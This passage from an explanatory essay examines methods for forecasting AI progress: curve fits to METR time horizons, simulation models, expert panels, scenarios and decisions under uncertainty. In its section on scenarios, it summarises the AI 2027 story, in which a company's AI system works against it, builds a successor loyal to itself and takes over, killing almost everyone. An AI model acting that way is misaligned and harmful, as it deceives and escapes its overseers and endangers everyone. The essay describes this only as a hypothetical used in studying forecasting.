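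The forecast for t = 1.1 is therefore almost the same as before the measurement: roughly a 50 percent chance of 1,000, 30 percent of a million and 20 percent of about 10. Its mean is about 304,000, which is not close to any of the curves. Nearly all of the mean comes from multiplying the highest ceiling by its weight, so adding a still higher ceiling with a weight of 1 percent could change the mean completely. The median, 1,000, is less sensitive to such an addition.

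Someone who started with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would still have almost the same weights after a reading of 10. The two forecasters would agree about the reading but disagree about t = 1.1 as much as they did at the start. Each has a proper probability distribution for the period after the singular date, but the model and data do not determine the weights, so they do not determine the prediction.

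Better measurement would help only up to a point. If the error were 1 percent and the forecaster knew the singular date exactly, a reading of 10.0 would cut the weight of the lower ceiling from 50 to about 8 percent. If the date also has to be estimated, a tiny change in it removes the difference between the two ceilings' predictions, and the reading loses most of its value as evidence. Real measurements of capability, such as METR's time horizons, are far less precise than in either case.

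A later reading would distinguish some of the curves. Given a reading of 70 at t = 0.99, again with a 10 percent error, the forecaster would put less than 1 percent of the weight on the curve with a ceiling of a million. The other two curves are still nearly equal at that time, so the curve with the lower ceiling would get about 71 percent and the curve with a peak 28 percent, nearly the original ratio of five to two.

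Averaging across the curves is still better than using only the one that fits best, which would hide the range of possible outcomes. The weights can also come from good arguments, such as a physical reason to expect a ceiling at a certain height. A weight chosen this way has to rest on the argument alone, because earlier growth data will not confirm or correct it in time.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

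The same choice between curves arises with real data. METR extrapolates its time-horizon series as an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits the same series with curves that level off, using 15 leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had considered a logistic curve and found its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, before their paper was published.

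They also built a second model around a particular account of recent progress. In their view, the gains from making models larger and training them on more data have been running out. Growth continued because developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The model multiplies the two contributions:

horizon = base capability × (1 + reasoning capability),

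leaving out constants, with each part following its own logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about 3 July 2026, after which one levels off and the other keeps climbing.

The single logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential, but Ge and colleagues chose the logistic's parameters to minimise this error, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. gjm found the same mismatch in the forum post about hyperbolas. Measuring squared error on the horizons themselves favours whichever curve fits the newest models best, since a 20 percent miss counts about a thousand times as much for a model with a 160-minute horizon as for one with a five-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison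 is unfair and that they calculated all their errors on data used in the fitting.

The plateau in the second model is an assumption, because a product of any fixed number of logistic curves must eventually level off, whatever the data. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With k technologies, growth begins as e^(kx), where x is time, and the growth rate falls as each technology in turn reaches its limit. Exponential growth can therefore continue only if new technologies keep being added to the product. The data help estimate when the known technologies will reach their limits.

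Later models allow a rough test of the single logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, and METR originally estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the fitted inflection. The curve therefore probably levels off below five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in spring 2026 had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR had revised its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about three and a half hours, but doubling that still puts the ceiling at only about seven hours.

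The exponential forecast was also too low. Ge and colleagues set out to question the long-run trend, in which horizons double every seven months. Extended from Opus 4.5, that trend gives only seven or eight hours by April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The two-part model, which follows the exponential until July, missed by a similar amount. The measurements are so uncertain that a single AI model's result is weak evidence against any of these curves, but the dispute was over whether the exponential was too high, not too low. No comparable test of the slowdown after July exists yet, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

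Ge and colleagues could reply that they never offered a forecast. They call continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile such extrapolations are, which the result hardly contradicts. They also expect a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and a defender could count whatever produced Mythos Preview as one. The model would then be consistent with the result, but it could not forecast progress without a separate prediction of breakthroughs, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

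### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Simulation models produce thousands of curves instead of a handful. The modeller writes down how AI research works, gives each uncertain parameter a range, and runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, turns uncertainty about parameters into a probability for each result.

Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has three uncertain inputs: how much full automation speeds up software progress at first, the returns ratio r, and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. They hold the stock of computing power constant. Running the model, they estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year. According to the AI Futures Project, they base r mainly on how quickly the computing power needed for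 a given performance has fallen. They then raise the estimate to allow for better performance at the same computing power, and express both gains as a larger number of researchers working in parallel.

The limits have the least evidence behind them. In the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author explained that the range came from interviews about how efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain and how large the gains could be. Other people then reviewed the answers. One reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements might be possible, so the range allows for those too. The author agreed that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

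To see how much this can matter, suppose software quality keeps doubling at the shrinking intervals in Chan and colleagues' example until it reaches a limit, then stops growing. The table shows how many years the progress made in the last 12 months before the limit would have taken at the starting pace.

| Limit, as a multiple of the starting level | Doublings to the limit | Progress in the fastest 12 months |
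|---|---|---|
| About a thousand | 10 | 3.3 years |
| About a million | 20 | 6.9 years |
| About a trillion | 40 | 14.4 years |

The three cases are identical for the first 17.7 months. All three pass the threshold of three years of progress in one, so a forecast of that size is fairly insensitive to mistakes about the limit, as long as r is above 1 and the limit is at least a thousandfold away. A forecast of ten years in one would depend almost entirely on the limit. So would any forecast of the final level of capability, because in this calculation that level is the limit the modeller chose.

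### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, the successor to the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, describes research in more detail. It measures capability by effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute rises, AI systems can do a growing share of coding tasks. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. In Jones's equation, research effort raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute.

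The AI Futures Project divides the simulated future into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a system whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they level off at the limits of intelligence. Along the way they become superintelligent, meaning that at virtually all cognitive tasks they are twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

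Suppose that after full automation only research taste improves, with no further gains in coding or computing power. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β again measure how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research then takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. If m is larger than β, the doublings get shorter, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β thus plays the part of the returns ratio r. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, co-author of the earlier forecast, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. The ratio is 0.79 and each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last, so the median case has no singular date from taste alone. But m would only have to be 27 percent higher to produce one, and the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations.

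These percentages leave out the limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Project says that the limits slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference to when superintelligence arrives. This is plausible, because the date of a milestone well below the limits depends mainly on how fast capability grows. But in a simulation with a taste-only singularity, the assumed limit keeps capability finite at T* and determines the level at which it settles afterwards, so sampling parameters a thousand times gives no information about that level beyond the modellers' assumptions.

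Even for the time before that, the choice of curve can matter more than the sampled parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expected the automated coder in about 2029 when he assumed that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. With a pure exponential and his other parameters unchanged, the date moved to 2034. It moved back to 2030 when he also used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent data.

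Kokotajlo had two explanations for the recent acceleration in horizons, and they lead to opposite forecasts. It could be the rise one would expect a year or two before horizons become infinite. Or it could be a temporary effect of a large expansion of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise on tasks. In that case, growth would slow again once this stage took up most of the computing power for training. Kokotajlo leaned towards the second explanation, partly because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, which nobody expects to go to infinity. He also considered giving each year some chance of a new paradigm that changes the slope. This is a reasonable way to allow for changes of regime, but a forecaster still has to supply the chance and the size of the change.

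The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Its simulations nevertheless run into the 2050s and beyond. It accepts that a dramatic departure from the model becomes more likely the longer the extrapolation.

### The updates of 2026

The forecasts moved quickly once new data arrived. According to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that they had shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. These revisions resemble the corrections for a shifted mean. They bring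 a forecast back into line with a trend that has already changed, and they would have been just as large if the change had proved temporary.

A later update dealt with a weakness in the method itself, that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. AI Futures added two other ways to set the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company as capability rises. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. In a simplified version, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling time of 5 months, so the time left is

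5 · log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months.

Each forecaster takes a weighted average of the three methods, with the most weight on uplift. All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures finds somewhat encouraging. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, with one reported exception, but they admit that they may have been biased without noticing. The similar dates are also only for the arrival of the automated coder. None of the three quantities has been measured in a period when AI systems do all the research, and the forecasts of what happens after the automated coder arrives rely on the same model of research taste whichever method set the date.

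The forecasters changed that later part of the model because of their reasoning about the process rather than new trends. The earlier version applied software improvements immediately. AI Futures now simulates the training run each improvement needs before it can take effect, which makes very fast explosions less likely, as one would expect from a longer generation time. The forecasters also made every forecast conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed development would not prove them wrong.

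Forecasters still have to adjust the simulated results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years. He raised this to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in the later update, corrected for the same omission more crudely. He capped the time from the automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, choosing at random between two years, five years, ten years and no cap. He also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for bottlenecks that the model might have missed.

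## Expert judgement, scenarios and decisions without a trend

Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments add some judgement to a forecast that is still mostly statistical. When no data series extends into the period in question, forecasters have to rely mainly on judgement. They can compare the coming change with earlier ones, survey experts or write scenarios. Someone who has to act can also look for a plan that works tolerably well whichever forecast is right.

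### Hanson's growth modes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can be used to forecast it. The best-known class for sudden changes in growth comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, going back two million years and based largely on population. In his account, the economy grows exponentially in one "mode" until a much faster mode takes over. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

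| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed relative to previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times | over 9.2 |

The date for industry is so late because the model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years.

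If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, its doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson was less sure when it would begin. If industry lasts for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, the next transition would fall in 1976, 1996 or 2072.

An infinite series of growth modes would reach a singularity at a finite date, although no single mode would. If each mode lasted ten doublings and was 150 times as fast as the last, a mode that doubled every two weeks would last 20 weeks, its successor would last less than a day, and the whole infinite series would take little more than 20 weeks. Hanson finds an infinite series unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. Unlike the fitted hyperbolas, his method gives a growth rate for the period after a change of regime.

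The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleadingly narrow, however. If all the speed-ups, including the next, are independent draws from one distribution, the next is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size. It therefore has only a one in two chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the previous three. Leaving out animal brains, whose growth Hanson admits is not directly comparable with that of output, reduces the chance to one in three.

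The choice of model matters at least as much. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which splits the industrial era into two modes. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but its speed-ups imply a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years.

We can also apply the rule to the last transition. A forecaster in the farming era who knew the two earlier speed-ups would have predicted that output would next double every 3.7 or 6.0 years, which is close to the fitted 6.3. But if farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have taken over only in about AD 3200. This test makes the rule look slightly better than it is, because Hanson estimated the earlier modes with later data. Similarly, when he refitted his model using only data up to 1900, he got nearly the same doubling time for industry but a transition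 in about 2060 instead of 2020.

Hanson repeated the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He suggested that machine intelligence was the most likely trigger and that the doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. But dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by his speed-ups of 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months. He thought it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them.

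### Disputes over the reference class

The class might not contain distinct transitions. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay based on similar estimates of world output, describes the acceleration as gradual. It lists the lengths of successive doublings since the year 0 as roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, followed by 20 and then more than 20. If the acceleration was gradual, there is no typical jump from which to forecast the next one.

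In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects that people can choose a reference class to suit the conclusion they want, which he calls "reference class tennis". Hanson compares self-improving AI with farming and industry. Another writer grouped it with beliefs that a new world is coming, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky suggests comparing it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which would imply a much more radical break than farming did.

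He accepts that reference classes sometimes work well. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. A forecaster in that setting can draw on many essays by many students, all written in much the same way. Growth modes provide only a handful of cases, which differ from one another about as much as they differ from AI.

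Hanson replied in the comments that he had never treated this one projection as the end of the argument. He said that any forecast relies on abstractions, and that "intelligence" and "self-improving" also need a track record before we can trust them. That is fair, but nobody has a record of forecasting changes of this size with either set of abstractions. A reader of *The Weak Inside View*, an earlier essay in the dispute, doubted "an extrapolation from four data points" but found the conclusion plausible because there was separate evidence that something big was coming.

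### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Surveys draw on what experts know, including arguments that nobody has put into a model. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a large forecasting tournament on world politics. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

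The April and May 2026 round covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

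The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. It would reach 50 percent in about 2058, so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

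These dates are closer to forecasts of when AI could take over research than to forecasts of T*. The survey comes closest to forecasting conditions after T* in a question about AI's importance by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent probability to the level of electricity, 24 percent to the level of agriculture and 11 percent to the top level, the rise of humans. This approach avoids extrapolating a trend but gives little detail, since the top level would presumably fit both a world that AI had made immensely rich and one where it had wiped people out.

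The panel has so far underestimated progress. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that performance on these problems outpaced most near-term expectations.

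A reader can allow for this by moving the panel's dates earlier, much as an intercept correction adjusts a model's forecasts. But there is no track record to use for correcting the panel's forecasts about a world that already has AGI.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks what will happen if some event occurs. It lets experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive discuss its effects. METR (2025) and the institute tried such questions in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much progress would accelerate given various hypothetical test results.

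Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the question "If AGI exists by 2035, will the United States economy grow by more than 10 percent in any year before 2041?" Both put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30 percent and the chance of such growth without it at 1 percent. Ana answers 50 percent because she expects AI to speed up the whole economy, while Ben answers 4 percent because he expects companies to adopt it slowly.

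| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 30% | 30% |
| Growth above 10 percent, if AGI exists by 2035 | 50% | 4% |
| Growth above 10 percent, if it does not | 1% | 1% |
| Growth above 10 percent overall | 15.7% | 1.9% |

The condition removes the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but the experts already agree on that. The remaining uncertainty is about how the economy behaves once AGI exists, and they have no data from such an economy. A more specific condition, such as "if AGI exists and companies adopt it within a year", would bring their answers closer together, but they would then disagree about how likely the condition is.

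Real experts resemble Ana and Ben. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey. They forecast the American economy first without assuming a scenario, then under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days.

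The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s, or 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress. AI experts expected 3.0 and 5.3 percent. For the years up to 2030, the economists' combined answers give an 80 percent range of 0.7 to 4.6 percent overall, and 1.2 to 6.4 percent with rapid progress. The range is wider under rapid progress, even though that condition fixes how fast AI advances. Karger and colleagues estimate that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will exist.

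An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years. Hanson's next mode would double it in about two weeks, and he also expects machine intelligence to be the cause. Economists defended their moderate forecasts by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity. So part of this disagreement is again about the reference class. The survey's summary also can't represent Hanson's view, because Karger and colleagues count any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent when they combine the answers. This cap is a reasonable way to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, but growth near a singular date would exceed it.

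A conditional forecast also does not estimate what the condition would cause, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in its politics and investment too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which uses similar scenarios, claims only to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

### Who resolves the question

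Forecasting platforms reward accuracy, so someone has to establish what happened. For vague events such as "rapid progress", the LEAP survey uses a later vote of its own panel. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that a forecast of the vote can differ a good deal from a forecast of the event.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel would recognise it 90 percent of the time, but would wrongly report it 20 percent of the time if progress were not rapid. The probability that the panel votes "rapid" is then

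0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", which is a third quantity, but its report had presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording. It defended the method by arguing that nobody can score a forecast of something people may still disagree about in 2030. titotal accepted the need for such questions but wanted the survey to ask for the experts' own beliefs too. The AGI question also depends on a vote, so the 80 percent figure is partly a forecast of the panel's opinions.

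A severe enough event could prevent the vote altogether. Suppose a platform asks whether AI will cause a general financial collapse by 2035, and a forecaster believes the chance is 20 percent. After a collapse, there is only a 25 percent chance that the platform still exists to score anyone. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast q and the result, which counts as 1 or 0. The expected penalty is

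0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²,

and it is smallest at q = 0.05/0.85, or about 6 percent. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore report 6 percent while believing 20. If no platform could survive the collapse, the best report would be zero. Prediction markets have the same problem, since winnings are worth little if there is nothing to spend them on.

Disruption can occur without a catastrophe. The definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so a company could use such a system privately for a year without it counting as AGI. Near a singular date, the question might also become obsolete between a panel's annual votes.

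One remedy is to reward people for predicting the answers of another skilled group, which a platform can do immediately. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about extreme events, but it reinforces any mistake the two groups share. Conditional questions are also hard to score, because the condition may never be met. Economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14 percent, so by their own estimate there is an 86 percent chance that nobody will ever be able to test their forecasts for that scenario.

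### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail to show how its parts fit together. *AI 2027*, whose time-horizon curve appeared earlier, follows a single story until autumn 2027 and then splits into two endings. By then the fictional leading AI company, OpenBrain, has evidence that its most capable system is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

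In the "race" ending, the committee continues development. The system builds a successor loyal to it, gains influence over the government and the economy, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and builds successors whose reasoning people can check. Humans keep control and become extremely rich, though a very small group holds most of the power.

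Both endings follow the same growth in capability until the committee votes. A growth equation could not be used to distinguish them, because it does not model the committee's decision, and neither could data from before the vote.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028. Such self-checks are unusual and useful, but the grades cover only the part of the story that both endings share, so even a perfect score for 2025 would not make one ending more likely than the other.

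The grade also reflects a single point in time. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates earlier in their first update of 2026, then slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a range of plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

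Dividing the possibilities into three cases does not make each one third likely. If slowing down and levelling off were counted separately, the same reasoning would give each of four cases a quarter, and the chance of acceleration would fall from 33 to 25 percent without any new evidence.

Detail also makes a story easier to believe but less likely to be true. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is only about 12 percent. One defence of *AI 2027* is that it was never expected to be right in every detail, and that a specific story exposes mistakes a vague one would hide. That is a good reason to write scenarios, but to turn one into a forecast, someone has to say which details matter and how probable they are.

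### A plan that tolerates every continuation

Analysts can also use scenarios to test plans. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, sets out a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts simulate each plan in a large number of possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, then revise the plan and try again. The aim is a plan that performs acceptably across the whole range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. RAND has used the method with water agencies in the American West, which have to plan for decades without knowing how the climate will change.

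Suppose a government must decide before T* how much to spend on emergency powers, inspectors and income support. The table gives made-up values, from 0 to 100, for how well each policy would turn out on three continuations. The government considers anything below 60 unacceptable.

| Policy | Capability levels off | Much faster exponential growth | Capability peaks and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 |
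| Prepare in stages | 85 | 70 | 75 |
| Commit everything now | 30 | 95 | 20 |

Preparing in stages is the only policy that is acceptable under every continuation, though it is not the best under any of them, so the government can choose it without deciding which continuation is most likely. The government would have to start the slowest preparations early, because the time left before T* shrinks along with the doubling time.

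The choice still depends on which continuations were included. If the table also had a continuation in which growth outran preparation in stages, giving that policy a score of 10, no policy in the table would be acceptable in every continuation. Including a far-fetched continuation could also rule out a good plan. Water planners can use old rainfall records to estimate how severe a drought can be, but there are no such records for the period after T*, so the values in the table are as much a matter of judgement as the choice of continuations.

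### Ranges of probability

Imprecise probabilities let people express how likely something is without giving an exact figure. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times may be confident that its chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who knows nothing about a bent coin might say only that the chance is between 20 and 80 percent. The formal theory uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

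To apply this to the table, let p be the probability of much faster exponential growth, and split the rest equally between the other two continuations. The expected values are

- Wait: 90·(1 − p)
- Prepare in stages: 80·(1 − p) + 70·p
- Commit everything now: 25·(1 − p) + 95·p

Preparing in stages has the highest expected value whenever p is between 12.5 and about 69 percent. A government that can only place p between 20 and 60 percent therefore doesn't need a more precise estimate to choose this option.

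With a range of 5 to 60 percent, waiting would be better at the low end and preparing in stages would be better at the high end. A cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest minimum expected value within the range. The minimum is 36 for waiting, 74 for preparing in stages and 28.5 for committing everything, so this rule favours preparing in stages. Other rules for imprecise probabilities would allow either waiting or preparing in stages.

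Many Bayesians consider the range an evasion. They argue that the government has to do something, and that to choose consistently it must act as if it had a single probability. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). One bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

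A person who assigns the claim a single probability will always find at least one of the bets worth taking, because the first is favourable below 60 percent and the second above 40. Someone with a range of 10 to 80 percent who follows the cautious rule will reject both bets when they are offered separately, and so give up a certain 5 dollars, because each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range.

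A defender of ranges can answer that someone who knows both bets are coming should evaluate them together. The pair is worth 5 dollars at every probability, so the cautious rule accepts it. This answer doesn't help someone who learns of the second bet only after refusing the first, and philosophers still disagree about how serious that case is.

The dispute matters to the government only if the best policy changes at some value within the range. Suppose it does, and that an adviser who puts p at 10 percent recommends waiting, while another who puts it at 20 percent recommends preparing in stages. The Bayesian is right that each has a consistent basis for acting, but if the continuations look the same before T*, no growth data available when the government must choose can show which estimate is better. Using a range doesn't avoid this problem, because someone has to choose the endpoints unless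 the range runs from 0 to 100 percent.
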